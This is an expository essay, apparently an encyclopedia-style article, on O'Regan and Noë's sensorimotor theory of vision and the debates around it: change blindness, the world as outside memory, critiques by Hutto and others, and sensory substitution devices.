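# O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness

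## The theory: seeing as skilled exploration

The sensorimotor theory of vision, a theory in psychology and the philosophy of mind, holds that seeing is something a whole animal does: it explores its surroundings with its eyes, with a practical grasp of how its movements change what reaches them. Most theories of vision hold instead that the brain builds an internal representation of the scene, and that activity in this representation gives rise to the experience of seeing. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) is the best-known statement of the sensorimotor theory. J. Kevin O'Regan, an experimental psychologist in Paris, had studied theoretical physics and then eye movements in reading. Alva Noë was a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

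O'Regan and Noë published their theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long "target article" together with short commentaries by other researchers and a reply by the authors. Their article appeared with more than thirty commentaries. Understanding what the theory claims requires reading the reply too, because in it they soften several statements that their critics had taken at face value. *Perception as self-organizing interaction*, from March 2026, still relies on the theory for a formal account of how bodily interaction gives rise to perceptual experience.

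### Two questions about vision

O'Regan and Noë open by asking why activity in nerve cells should produce the experience of seeing. They accept that parts of the visual cortex contain maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina, and that these maps carry information. But a map does not explain why the world looks spread out in space, still less why activity in the map should feel like anything. Other researchers had looked for the source of experience elsewhere. Francis Crick and Christof Koch, among others, connected consciousness with groups of neurons that oscillate together at 40 to 70 cycles per second. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff suggested quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells.

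O'Regan and Noë raise the same objection to every proposal that some neural process generates consciousness. Even if synchronised oscillations matched reports of consciousness perfectly, we would still need to know why they generate it, since oscillations occur throughout nature without doing so. Later in the article, they imagine neuroscientists finding a tiny projection room in a macaque's pineal gland, with a screen showing whatever the monkey is seeing at that moment. This would be an ideal neural correlate, but it wouldn't explain how monkeys see. The argument is a good one, but it may also count against their own theory, because one can ask why any physical process, including exploration, should feel like something.

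The second question is why experiences differ as they do. Seeing red is nothing like hearing a sound, and it is more like seeing pink than like seeing black. If red and pink light stimulate the eye's receptors in nearly the same proportions, that would explain why the two colors look alike only if similar brain activity must produce similar experiences, which is part of what needs explaining. Most scientists had settled for some version of Johannes Müller's nineteenth-century doctrine of specific nerve energies, which attributes the differences between the senses to the separate nerve pathways that serve them.

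### Sensorimotor contingencies

To illustrate their alternative, O'Regan and Noë describe engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable, so the engineers no longer know what the lights and dials indicate or what the levers do. They move the levers, watch what changes on the panel, and gradually work out which lever turns the vessel, which lights belong to the sensors on its hull and which to those on its arms.

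The brain, on this view, is in a similar position. Nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as visual or auditory. What the brain can discover is how its input changes when the body moves, and these lawful relations between movement and sensory change are what the theory calls sensorimotor contingencies. (The comparison has a weakness that will matter later. It puts a team of reasoning engineers where the brain should be.)

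Some contingencies depend on the sense organ and can be called apparatus-related. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts. It expands when the body moves forward, contracts when the body moves back, and goes blank during a blink. Blinks and eye movements do not affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at each ear, and stepping towards the source makes the sound louder without changing its pitch.

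Object-related contingencies depend on the thing perceived. A viewer sees only the front of a solid object, and hidden parts come into view as they walk round it. The object's image shrinks with distance, and its colour changes in regular ways as the light changes. A person can learn about the same shape by touch, which has no point of view, often involves enclosing the object in the hand, and also works in the dark. Sighted adults are so used to the visual rules that they hardly notice them, but people who gain their sight late do. One patient, born blind with cataracts, was astonished at how drastically a round coin changed shape when it turned. A boy of thirteen or fourteen, whom the surgeon William Cheselden treated in the 1720s, could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket.

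Based on such cases, O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved relative to the other. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it. They concede that the division between the two kinds of contingency is somewhat artificial, because some effects depend on both the eye and the object. A solid object, for example, shows only one face at a time both because the eye looks from one place and because the object has several sides.

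The straight line is their best worked example. When a viewer fixes on the midpoint of a long horizontal line, the line's image forms an arc across the back of the eye. When the eye turns upward, off the line, the image moves to a different arc, which would be curved if the retina were flattened. The change in the cortex is even greater, because the centre of the retina samples the scene far more densely than the edges do. The line first activates a region that is fat in the middle and tapers towards its ends. After the movement it activates a thin, banana-shaped region, with hardly any information about colour. Yet the line still looks straight. The usual explanation requires a mechanism that undoes the distortion and another place in the brain to hold the corrected version.

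If the eye instead moves *along* the line, the same receptors are stimulated before and after the movement, because a straight line is unchanged when shifted along its own length (O'Regan and Noë assume, for simplicity, that it has no ends). Since the set of stimulated receptors, *S*, stays the same, so does *f*(*S*), where *f* is any fixed rule by which the brain encodes what the receptors send. Even if the optic nerve were scrambled, or the retina crumpled so that the line's image came out wiggly, movement along the line would still leave the pattern of stimulation unchanged.

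So a brain can detect something about straightness without first decoding a picture, much as the engineers could make sense of their panel without a wiring diagram. This shows that the information is available but leaves open whether brains use it. O'Regan and Noë remark that few researchers had developed the idea that the brain might use such laws to code what it sees.

### Mastery and awareness

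According to the theory, to see, an animal must be exploring its surroundings in a way governed by both kinds of contingency, and it must be exercising its mastery of them. The contingencies alone are not enough, because they hold for a camera on a swivel as much as for an eye.

O'Regan and Noë explain mastery with the example of a missile guidance system chasing an aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the plane's image shifts to the right, and when it slows down, the image shrinks. A working system is "tuned to" these relations and uses them to stay on target. In a broken system, the camera still takes in the scene and the system still registers it, but can't make proper use of it. The system has then lost its mastery, though O'Regan and Noë add that it keeps a kind of "ineffectual mastery". Mastery also depends on the system's purpose. If the same machinery were installed in a funfair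 ride, it should lunge and brake in ways that would make it useless as a weapon, so mastery there would mean following different laws.

In people, mastery is practical. Nobody could list how a curved surface's appearance should change as the eyes move over it, but new glasses make those changes slightly wrong, and for a while the wearer sees distortions whenever the head moves. Seeing also requires using that mastery at the time. People have skills for looking at bottles, faces, staircases and much else, but they see a bottle only while using the skills that fit bottles. Similarly, a missile may store programs for many kinds of aircraft and run only the one for the plane ahead.

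On this theory, a perceiver can see while keeping still. Several commentators thought the theory required movement, and objected that paralysed people see perfectly well. O'Regan and Noë replied that seeing depends on knowing how movement *would* change the input, and that a paralysed person can see, provided that she once had some control over what reached her eyes. O'Regan and Degenaar later compared the perceiver with a jeweller who keeps still while soldering a ring and a dancer who pauses for a moment, both of whom are in the middle of doing something skilled.

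For O'Regan and Noë, exploration and mastery amount to seeing in the full sense only when the perceiver also uses the exercise of that mastery in thought, planning, speech or action. They call this combination visual awareness. Suppose a man is driving while talking to a friend. His eyes take in a blue sky, oncoming traffic and a red car in front, and he steers and brakes accordingly. But he is busy with the conversation and it does not occur to him that the car is red, so with respect to the colour he is no better than an automatic pilot. Once he thinks about the colour, mentions it or lets it affect a decision, he is visually aware of it and sees it in the full sense.

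Awareness comes in degrees. A driver waiting at a traffic light may realise that he is going to be late without noticing that the light is red. A driver who notices the red may still miss the lamp's unusual shape. O'Regan and Noë accept that machines are aware exactly to the extent that they can plan and behave rationally. They would attribute more awareness to a chess program if it could lose on purpose to spare a child's feelings.

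O'Regan and Noë waver somewhat over how much awareness requires. At first they say the driver lacks it because he is not *using* the information about colour. Much later in the article, they treat the distracted driver as somewhat aware because he could say what he was looking at if someone asked. Being able to use information is a much weaker requirement than using it, and since they identify seeing with a kind of doing, they ought to specify which one their theory needs.

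### What is left for the brain to do

Because O'Regan and Noë treat seeing as an activity, they give the brain a different role from the one most neuroscientists give it. They hold that neural activity is necessary for seeing but not sufficient, and that it makes possible the mastery of contingencies and the exercise of that mastery. They compare seeing to dancing with a partner. The dancer needs a working brain, but no state of that brain amounts to the dance, because the dance also includes the partner's pulls, shifts of weight and rebounds. The same posture can occur in different dances, and they argue that the same neural state can likewise underlie different experiences, depending on what the eyes and the surroundings are doing.

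Dreams are a problem for the comparison, since a dreamer has no partner. In reply to commentators, O'Regan and Noë accept that neural activity during a dream is enough to produce the dreamer's experience. They add that the dreamer still has sensorimotor knowledge, and that dreams lack the steadiness of waking sight. Writing on a sign, for example, tends to change each time the dreamer looks back at it. They may well be right about this, but they had stated without qualification in the article that no neural state would be sufficient to produce experience, and they give up that claim for dreams.

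O'Regan and Noë acknowledge that much of their theory has long-standing precedents. Their main inspiration was Donald MacKay, who asked in the 1960s what a blind person feels when holding a bottle. If the hand stays still, the skin soon adapts and sends very little information to the brain. The person still feels a whole bottle, because the brain is ready for smooth glass if the fingers slide, a narrowing if they move up to the neck, and the rough edge of a paper label if they move down. MacKay thought that seeing a bottle was much the same. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 of a man looking at a thimble who is prepared for how it will look from nearer or farther off, without having to picture this beforehand. James Gibson, the founder of ecological psychology, argued that a moving observer finds the information needed for vision in patterns that stay constant through the movement.

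Boris Velichkovsky and Sebastian Pannasch, two commentators from Dresden, felt déjà vu. They observed that someone rebels against the idea that the mind is a mirror every forty years or so, and that Soviet psychologists in the 1960s had even searched, without much success, for eye movements that could explain colour perception. O'Regan and Noë name two new elements in their theory. First, they separate contingencies due to the sense organ from those due to objects, and use chiefly the former to explain why the senses feel different. Second, they hold that exploring *is* the experience, so nothing further has to produce experience in the brain. Here they differ from Gibson, who treated constant patterns as a source of information about the world. In their theory, the patterns are part of what a sensation is. The approach also led to new experiments, above all on change blindness, the failure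 to notice large changes in a scene when something hides the moment of change.

### What kind of knowledge?

Because the theory makes actual movement optional, it relies mostly on the perceiver's knowledge of how input changes with movement, and critics soon asked what this knowledge was. It looks like something stored in the head. The commentators Benjamin Tatler, Brian Scholl and Daniel Simons saw a paradox: to register that the input has changed, a brain must keep some trace of the earlier input, and that trace is an internal representation.

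In their reply, O'Regan and Noë concede that the visual system stores information from moment to moment, and even that knowledge of the laws "must surely be represented". But they deny that anyone sees by having a representation, since seeing lies in how the animal uses it. They also defend themselves against the charge of behaviourism by writing that the brain forms concepts out of contingencies and manipulates them as an expert system might. This is an odd comparison for a theory of skill, because an expert system is a program that applies stored rules.

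The philosopher Daniel Hutto, in *Knowing what?* (2005), starts from Ryle's distinction between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. Ryle had argued that skill cannot consist in following rules one knows, because knowing when and how to apply a rule would take another rule, and so on without end. O'Regan and Noë say their theory rests on know-how, yet they write of the brain judging, assuming and concluding. They also describe seeing a stationary object in terms of knowledge *that*: the perceiver knows that if the eye moved left, the image would shift one way on the retina. When Hutto rewrites this as know-how, the claim becomes that people see because they know how to move their eyes so as to shift an image on the retina, which hardly anyone knows how to do.

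Hutto also doubts that there is anything for the brain to master. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without being tuned to it, and the law merely describes how bodies fall. The broken missile, with its ineffectual mastery, could equally be credited with perfect mastery of the contingencies it actually follows, and only its designers' intentions count against this. Evolution can supply a similar standard for eyes and lungs, but lungs do not fail because they lack knowledge. Hutto also rejects O'Regan's comparison of seeing to tying one's shoelaces, because nobody can show another person how to see, whereas someone who cannot explain how to tie a lace can still show a child how to do it.

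Hutto would therefore keep the contingencies but drop the claim that perceivers know them. How an object looks depends on facts about the perceiver's body and its dealings with that object, which the perceiver need not know at any level. A review of the field, *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025), lends this some support: even a simple homeostatic process, which holds a quantity steady, seems to be enough for attunement to appear. But not much of a theory remains. Hutto admits that the reduced version, on which seeing is an activity of exploring the world, could almost pass for a definition of "seeing".

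The best reason for keeping knowledge in the theory comes from the 2001 reply. Someone who has just put on goggles that reverse the visual field has a different experience from someone who has worn them long enough to adapt. Yet every movement has the same effect on the input of both, so the contingencies are identical, and the difference must come from something about the perceiver. Hutto could answer that the adapted wearer has acquired new habits of response and that "knowledge" is too grand a word for them, but that would leave little disagreement between the two sides.

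In his later answer, Noë partly agrees with him. *The enactive approach* (2021) suggests that "sensorimotor knowledge enactivism" would be a better name for the view, because the view relies on knowledge of the contingencies, not merely on the fact that they hold. This knowledge is practical, and animals without language have it. It belongs to the whole animal rather than to its brain, and Noë thinks it is best understood as habit, which people neither control deliberately nor merely undergo. He also warns against inferring what an animal's experience is like from what its brain does or does not represent. By the same reasoning, the brain might well represent the laws, as O'Regan and Noë granted in their 2001 reply, without turning the animal's skill into a set of propositions.

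That still does not explain how mastery works. *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, a 2014 paper by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, proposes a mechanism. Predictive processing is the view that the brain models the causes of its sensory input, uses those models to predict future input, and revises them when the predictions fail. Seth adds that the models also cover movements the perceiver has not made and may never make. They predict, for example, how much more of a tomato would appear if the head moved to the left. On his account, mastery of an object's contingencies consists of having a good stock of these conditional predictions, and the richer the stock, the more the object seems to be really there. Seth uses this to explain synaesthesia, in which a person may, for example, see printed letters as coloured. He argues that the colours do not seem to belong to the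 world because the brain has few predictions about how they would change with movement.

Seth's proposal suits the reply of 2001, with its represented laws and potential movements, better than it suits Noë's later position. Others wanted the theory to rely less on what is inside the head. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, points out that "mastery" can mean either a state of the perceiver's internal organisation or something that also includes the world, and urges Seth to shift the emphasis from the brain to the world. The choice matters because, as Loughlin argues in *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative*, if it is enough that a person once moved and learned from it, a defender of the traditional view can accept everything the theory says about skill and still hold that the brain, once trained by movement, does the seeing by itself.

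## Does seeing need a detailed picture in the brain?

If seeing is a skill that people exercise on the world in front of them, their brains may not need to copy that world. O'Regan and Noë think that there is no copy, and that the only pictorial or three-dimensional version of a scene a viewer needs is the scene itself. Their 2001 article builds on O'Regan's 1992 argument that the world serves as an outside memory, where viewers look up visual detail when they need it.

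O'Regan and Noë believe that looking works much like thinking about a familiar place. A woman sitting in her office knows a great deal about her home, but the details of each room come to mind only when she thinks about that room. Similarly, when she wonders about the pattern on a curtain, she finds out by moving her eyes or her attention to it. Before that, light from the curtain may reach her retina and her visual system may analyse it, but she lacks visual awareness of the pattern because she is not yet using the information in thought or action.

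Most people would object that they see the whole room at once. O'Regan and Noë reply that people have this impression because whenever they check whether they see some part of the room, they must attend to that part, and then they do see it. In the same way, a refrigerator light seems to be always on because opening the door to check turns it on.

O'Regan and Noë draw two different conclusions from this. They say that an unattended object "is not actually being seen", but on the same page they say that we "really are seeing the whole scene", because we can get any detail with a flick of the eye. The philosopher Justin Broackes, one of the commentators, objects to the first conclusion. While he looks at the books in front of him, he is also aware of a sheet of paper to the left. He can tell roughly how big it is and which way it lies, and he would notice if someone moved it. This seems right,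 and O'Regan and Noë could have agreed with him on the basis of their second conclusion.

Easy access does not by itself make a scene vivid. Someone with her back to a precipice knows she could turn and look at it, but the drop feels far less present than when she faces it. O'Regan and Noë attribute the difference to transients, the sudden local changes in light to which the visual system is especially sensitive. Transients draw attention to where they occur, so people normally see whatever changes in front of them and feel that they are monitoring the whole scene. Ordinary memory has no such signal, so "no whistle will blow" if someone forgets a Latin noun overnight.

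### Steady scenes and blind spots

The idea of an outside memory would also remove two old problems about vision. The first is why the room appears to stay still even though its image sweeps across the retina with every saccade, the jump the eyes make from one point to another. Many researchers supposed that the brain pastes successive snapshots into an inner panorama, using a signal about the direction of the eyes to place each one. But the signal seems too inaccurate for this. Measurements imply that it registers a movement up to 200 milliseconds before the eye starts to move, and becomes accurate only about a second after the eye has landed. Viewers also do not fuse what they see before and after a saccade, except perhaps in a small area around the point where the eyes are about to land.

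O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain does not need to assemble a panorama. On their account, a cup looks stationary because the viewer knows how its image would shift if her eyes moved. If the image did *not* shift when they moved, the cup would not look stationary. The brain still needs some information about where the eyes are pointing so that the viewer can reach for the cup. O'Regan and Noë suggest that groups of neurons carry this information mixed with information from the retina. They cite a model by Alexandre Pouget and Terrence Sejnowski in which simple combinations of such mixed signals give an object's position relative to the head, without a coherent map of the visual field. These signals are still an internal representation in the broad sense, though not a pictorial one.

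The second problem is the blind spot. About 17 degrees to the side of the centre of gaze, each eye has a patch five to seven degrees across where it detects nothing, because the optic nerve leaves the eyeball there. People do not notice a hole. O'Regan and Noë use an example from touch to argue that the brain need not fill it in. If you feel your face with your hand, your nose may fall between two fingers, but it does not seem to have vanished. You can use the gap to learn about its size and shape. Similarly, they argue, the way stimulation changes as an object passes into the blind spot gives the brain information about the object. If the stimulation did not change, the brain would have reason to conclude that it was hallucinating.

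There is evidence that something like filling in takes place. Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama measured how long the inside of a bright disc takes to fill in, and Peter De Weerd and colleagues found cells in the visual cortex whose responses matched the time that holes in a texture take to disappear from view. O'Regan and Noë accept these findings and deny only that the processes serve to complete a picture. They point out that a fast flickering light looks continuous because the visual system adds up light over short periods, but surely nobody thinks it does this to repair an inner film. The reply is fair, but it makes the dispute harder to settle by experiment, because O'Regan and Noë can accept any process that is discovered and still deny that it completes a picture.

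### Changes and objects that people miss

O'Regan and Noë say that they do not intend their data as a test of the theory. They are offering a general framework, which no experiment can directly verify, and they compare it to Michael Faraday's idea of a field of force, which they regard as more a new definition of force than a theory. They also allow that each finding may have another, local explanation. But their conclusion says that the robustness of the change-blindness results "serves to vindicate the framework itself", which is inconsistent with denying that the data test it. The experiments are better read as evidence against the rival belief that looking at a scene gives the brain a complete and lasting picture of it.

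In a typical experiment, viewers look at a natural scene in which one large object repeatedly shifts, changes colour, or disappears and comes back. They are told that something is changing and asked to find it. Normally the transient would reveal the change at once. In the flicker version, a very brief flicker covers the whole scene at the moment of change and swamps the transient. In the "mudsplash" version, a few small patches appear elsewhere in the picture at that moment, like mud hitting a windscreen, and draw attention to the wrong places. A blink, a saccade or a cut in a film can also hide the change. Viewers often have great difficulty finding the change, although it is obvious to anyone who knows where to look. When O'Regan and his colleagues recorded eye movements during the task, many viewers were looking straight at the object when it changed and still missed the change.

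In a related failure called inattentional blindness, people busy with one task do not report an unexpected object in plain view. Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen superimposed two films in 1975 and found that viewers could follow one without noticing the other. In later experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, people judging which arm of a cross was longer often failed to notice an extra shape beside it.

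Richard Haines had eight experienced airline pilots land in a flight simulator in poor visibility, using a display that projected flight information onto the windscreen. On some approaches, a large jet stood on the runway. According to O'Regan and Noë, two of the pilots missed it on both occasions and landed through it. The passage they quote from Haines in a note is less dramatic. The experimenters stopped one captain's run at 50 feet and, when he was surprised, told him that the equipment had probably failed. Both pilots saw the jet the second time, without the projected display, and broke off their landings. Even so, both had been about to land on an aircraft the first time, and one of them said after watching the video, "I honestly didn't see anything on that runway."

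Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested in another way whether people build up an internal picture of what they look at. If they do, they should search a display faster as it becomes familiar. Subjects searched for a target symbol among other symbols, and the display stayed on the screen while only the target changed from one search to the next. The time they took per item did not fall, even after 350 searches of one display. When people memorised the display and then searched it with nothing on the screen, they were faster than when they could see it.

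O'Regan and Noë conclude that a visible display may oblige people to use the world as their memory even when their own memory would serve them better. This is plausible, but the faster search also shows that people can store such a display. The experiment therefore shows that people rely on the world while the display is in front of them, but their brains may still have stored some of it.

### What is missing when a change goes unnoticed?

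To notice a change, a viewer has to take in the original object, keep some record of it through the interruption, and compare that record with what is there now. If any of these steps fails, she will say she noticed nothing. Broackes imagines a scene in which a car vanishes and leaves a wall visible behind it. The viewer may well have seen first the car and then the wall, without realising that one had replaced the other. He compares her to someone who can't find the difference between two versions of a drawing on a cereal packet, or who sees all the letters in a grid and finds NOSE but misses STEP.

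Change blindness therefore counts against a particular kind of inner picture, one that is complete, outlasts the interruption, and is open to automatic comparison with the next view. It can't show that the viewer never saw the object, or that no trace of the object remained in the brain. (Nor would noticing the change prove that there was a picture, since a note to the effect of "car, left" would be enough.)

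One alternative is that the brain forms a detailed picture and the next image erases it. O'Regan and Noë reply in a note that this is hard to reconcile with the mudsplash experiments, and with the finding that it matters whether the changed item is of central or marginal interest in the scene. A flicker that erased the picture should erase the interesting parts too.

But an experiment by Mark Becker and colleagues, which the commentators Victor Lamme and Rogier Landman describe, makes the idea of overwriting harder to dismiss. When a cue directed viewers' attention after the first scene had disappeared and before the altered one came on, change blindness largely went away. The first scene was no longer there to look at, so the viewers must have drawn on something they had kept. Lamme and Landman infer that people briefly hold a rich record of a scene, that only the attended parts pass into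 the more durable working memory, and that the new scene overwrites the rest. The two sets of results are compatible if attention determines what is kept, which would also explain the effect of interest.

Peter De Graef and colleagues, who studied vision across eye movements in Leuven, agree that viewers do not fuse successive snapshots. But they list experiments in which an object's orientation, position, shape, internal structure or path of motion, taken in before a saccade, affected how people processed the object afterwards. In one of their own studies, viewers moved their eyes to a target while other objects were in view. These other objects were later easier to identify than a new object in the same place, even though viewers were no longer attending to them and may never have done so. The advantage vanished if an object had changed location, so it came from the brain's record of what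 was where, not from general familiarity with that kind of object.

De Graef and colleagues grant that this record is not the source of visual consciousness, and that people often have no conscious access to it. They ask what it is for if the world is always there to consult, and suggest that it guides exploration. Someone who uses the world as an outside memory still has to know where to look things up, and without some internal guide to the scene she would search at random. This is a good objection because they start from the theory's own account of seeing and conclude that exploration needs an internal representation.

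The philosopher Jonathan Cohen observes that people can remember the colour of the coffee cup they used yesterday even when it is shut in a cupboard and cannot serve as an outside memory. They must have kept some state that is about the cup, came from seeing it, and can affect what they later think and do. Such a state is an internal visual representation, though it need not resemble a picture. Cohen is unsure whether O'Regan and Noë mean to deny that such states exist, since much of their wording is ambiguous. Broackes also finds them ambiguous, because they sometimes reject only brain states with "the metric properties of a picture" and sometimes reject internal representation in general. He thinks they give no good argument for the general rejection.

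In their reply, O'Regan and Noë settle for a narrower claim, that the visual system does store information from moment to moment but that having this information is not what makes us see. This answers Cohen, who had asked for little more. De Graef and colleagues' point still largely stands, because a record that guides the eyes contributes to seeing even if it does not produce the experience. The narrower claim also makes the theory less novel. Ernst Niebur, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, suspected that few serious thinkers still believed in a movie screen inside the brain.

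### Surprise, and what people really fail to see

According to O'Regan and Noë, ordinary people believe that the world is full of detail and that they have access to it, and only theorists go on to suppose that the detail is in the head. O'Regan and Noë criticise the philosopher Daniel Dennett for attributing to everyone the belief that the visual field is sharp and uniform out to its edges.

Dennett replies in his commentary by asking why people are so surprised to learn how little colour and detail they can make out at the edge of vision. They laugh and shriek when he shows them. In one such demonstration, someone brings four or five coloured pencils in from the side, and the viewer can't accurately report the order of the colours even when the pencils are only a few degrees from the centre of gaze. To be surprised by this, people must have believed they could see more. O'Regan and Noë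 themselves provide evidence of such a belief when they write that missing a repeated change in full view is "very troubling" and contradicts one's impression of seeing everything.

Dennett is right that people believe something false, but it is less clear that their false belief is about a picture in the brain. A pilot who is shocked to learn that he missed a jet may only have overrated his ability to notice things, and the viewer with the pencils may be used to checking colours with a glance, which isn't allowed in the demonstration. If so, people are wrong about how much they take in without moving their eyes, and have no opinion about what is in their brains. This is close to what O'Regan and Noë say, though they should then admit that ordinary perceivers do make a mistake. Dennett thought the difference between his view and theirs was small and counted them as "on the same team".

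More recent work raises doubts about how much people miss. In most studies of inattentional blindness, researchers ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and count those who say no as blind to the object. In a large 2025 study, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues followed this yes-or-no question with others that required a choice, such as where the object had been or what colour it was. People who had said they noticed nothing still chose correctly more often than expected by chance.

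Nartker and colleagues also included trials in which no unexpected object appeared. People who say they noticed nothing may have seen nothing, or they may have had a faint impression that they were unwilling to vouch for. By comparing answers with and without an object, researchers can separate sensitivity to the object from readiness to say yes. People were generally biased towards reporting that they had not noticed anything. Nartker and colleagues conclude that many people whom earlier studies would have called blind to the object had some remaining awareness of it.

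The conclusion about awareness is open to question, because correct guesses do not prove that the guesser experienced anything. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex guess well about objects that they insist they can't see, and O'Regan and Noë allow that unnoticed stimuli can influence behaviour. They also hold that awareness comes in degrees, so they could accept that people were faintly aware of the unexpected shape, but they would then have to give up the unqualified claim that people in these experiments do not see it.

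The correct guesses are evidence about representation whichever way that question is answered. The object has gone by the time the experimenter asks about its colour, so the viewer must answer from something they retained. One colour or one location is far less than a detailed picture, but an outside memory could not supply even that. It is also uncertain when the rest is lost. Ronald Rensink, who worked with O'Regan on the original flicker experiments, still treats it as an open question in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (2025) whether people who fail to report an object never experienced it or experienced it and forgot.

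## Do laws of movement and sensation explain how the senses differ?

Storing information about a scene may help a person see it, but it doesn't explain why seeing a bell is so unlike hearing one, since the brain also stores information about sounds. Müller attributed the difference to the nerves, and modern versions of his doctrine add the part of the cortex those nerves lead to. O'Regan and Noë object, as they do to other neural explanations of experience, that even if a chemical transmitter or a calculation were found only in the visual cortex, this would not explain why it should go with seeing.

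O'Regan and Noë think the senses differ because movement affects each of them according to different laws. For example, turning the eyes or blinking changes how a bell looks but not how it sounds or feels. Stepping towards the bell changes how it looks and sounds, but touch gives no information about it until the hand reaches it. They therefore think vision doesn't need a special nervous energy to set it apart from the other senses, just as horse riding doesn't need an "essence" to make it feel different from motorcycling.

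The riding comparison gives the theory only limited support. Riding a horse feels different partly because of sensations such as warmth, smell and jolting, and the theory has to explain sensations. Three reviewers of the article suggested that Müller's view could be defended if the pathways from different sense organs performed different calculations. O'Regan and Noë accept in a note that this is close to their own proposal, but insist that the relations between movement and input must differ too.

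Some findings are evidence against tying each sense to a region of cortex. Skilled Braille readers feel dots even though information from their fingertips seems to reach the visual cortex. Researchers have also rewired ferrets so that the auditory cortex processes visual information. But the Braille reader's signals still start in the skin and the ferret's in the eye, so both cases are consistent with Müller's original doctrine about nerves. Testing whether nerves or laws explain how the senses differ requires a case in which signals from one sense organ follow laws typical of another.

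### Sensing at a distance through the skin

Charles Lenay built a very simple device that links movement to sensation. A blind or blindfolded person wears a single light sensor on a forefinger and hears a beep or feels a vibration whenever it points straight at a light. At any moment, the device gives one signal or none. The user can find the light's direction by moving the finger sideways, and its distance by swinging the arm in an arc while keeping the sensor aimed at the light.

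The geometry is easier to follow with the sensor on the forearm. Suppose the light lies straight ahead of the shoulder at distance *L*, and the upper arm, of length 1, makes an angle *a* with the line of the shoulders. The elbow is then sin *a* ahead of the shoulder and cos *a* to the side. The direction of the forearm depends on *a* together with the elbow angle *b*, which is 180° when the arm is straight and 270° when it bends at a right angle. A line along the forearm crosses the line straight ahead of the shoulder at a distance of sin *a* − cos *a* · tan(*a* + *b*), so the sensor points at the light when

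*L* = sin *a* − cos *a* · tan(*a* + *b*).

With the shoulder at 30°, the elbow must be at 270° for a light two arm-lengths away and at about 254° for one four arm-lengths away. With the shoulder at 60°, the elbow must be at about 234° for the nearer light and 219° for the farther one. Each distance has its own curve relating the two angles, and a user who swings the arm without losing the beep follows one of these curves. The method quickly becomes less precise with distance. With the shoulder at 30°, moving the light from four to eight arm-lengths away changes the elbow angle by only about 7°. O'Regan and Noë point out that the same law would hold for the many muscle signals that correspond to these angles, since the brain does not receive the angles as numbers.

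Users soon say that they no longer notice beeps or vibrations and instead sense objects out in front of them. They may sense an object even while the device is silent. Where the vibrator sits on the body also makes no difference. Blind people who use a cane likewise feel the pavement rather than the handle. A viola player O'Regan knew spilled hot tea on his instrument and was surprised not to feel it.

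These reports are good evidence that where a thing seems to be depends on how the signal changes with movement, not on which patch of skin it comes from. They don't show that touch has become another sense. For evidence of that, O'Regan and Noë turn to a richer device that the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues developed around 1970. It converted the image from a television camera into a pattern of vibration on the user's skin, often on the back, using a grid of at most about 20 by 20 vibrators.

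When the camera was fixed, blind users generally failed to identify the objects in front of it. They succeeded only when they could move the camera themselves, and then they began to locate the objects in the space around them. Those who had learned with vibrators on the back could switch to the forehead without difficulty. In one version the vibrators were in two blocks of 200, one on each side of the spine, but users perceived no gap down the middle of the scene. Once, someone moved the camera's zoom control while a trained user was wearing the device, and the pattern on his back suddenly expanded. He threw up his arms and jerked his head backwards, away from something that seemed to be coming at him from the front.

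O'Regan and Noë call users' failure to identify objects with a fixed camera an "empirical verification" of the central idea of their theory. But moving the camera also gives the user more information, because it supplies many views of the object and keeps the pattern on the skin changing. A stricter test would play one user's moving pattern to a second user who had no control over it. If the second user also learned to identify objects, then the changing pattern would matter more than control of the camera.

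### Is it seeing?

Bach-y-Rita put the word "see" in quotation marks. He reported that his users were disappointed when they examined pictures of people they loved, or erotic pictures, because they felt nothing. O'Regan and Noë reply that such feelings may be tied to the senses a person was using when they first formed loves and desires, which for a blind person would not include sight. They also point out that people who are colour-blind or have very poor eyesight still see. The device gives no colour or binocular depth, and its resolution is very low, but its patterned input shifts and grows with movement as a retinal image does, and this should count as some degree of seeing.

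Lenay was less sure. In a passage that O'Regan and Noë quote in a note, he and his colleagues write that the device adds a new way of being in touch with the world rather than substituting one sense for another. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray developed a similar doubt in *Reading the world through the skin and ears* (2012), where they compare using such a device to reading. A reader learns to get from print much of what she could get from speech, and with practice she goes straight to the meaning, but reading does not become a form of hearing. Similarly, a practised user of the device has built a new skill on top of touch, and the touch is still there.

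The comparison fits the evidence well, since users can still attend to the vibration on their skin, especially if it itches or hurts. It fits less well with the man who jerked back from the zoom, although that is a single anecdote. The devices show that the laws of movement can give touch some of the spatial character of vision. Nobody knows whether they can give it the rest, because no device has come close to reproducing all the laws that govern the eye.

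Bach-y-Rita raised a different objection in a commentary with Steven Hasse. He agreed that movement was important in his own studies, but he thought O'Regan and Noë saw little role for the brain and treated the failure of other explanations as proof of theirs. Mastering the laws of movement and using them in planning must depend on "high-level brain events", so the theory needs an account of those events. O'Regan and Noë replied that only a dualist could think the brain plays no role, and that neuroscientists should look for the mechanisms behind each capacity involved in seeing. They thus concede most of the objection, and their reply leaves room for a mixed view in which the laws of movement shape the brain's processing, which then determines what the experience is like.

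### Goggles and still eyes

An experimenter can also change the laws of sight and see whether experience changes with them. In experiments that began in the 1890s, people wore goggles that turned the visual world upside down or swapped left and right. At first they could hardly do anything. Within days they could move around, and after about two weeks they said the world felt normal.

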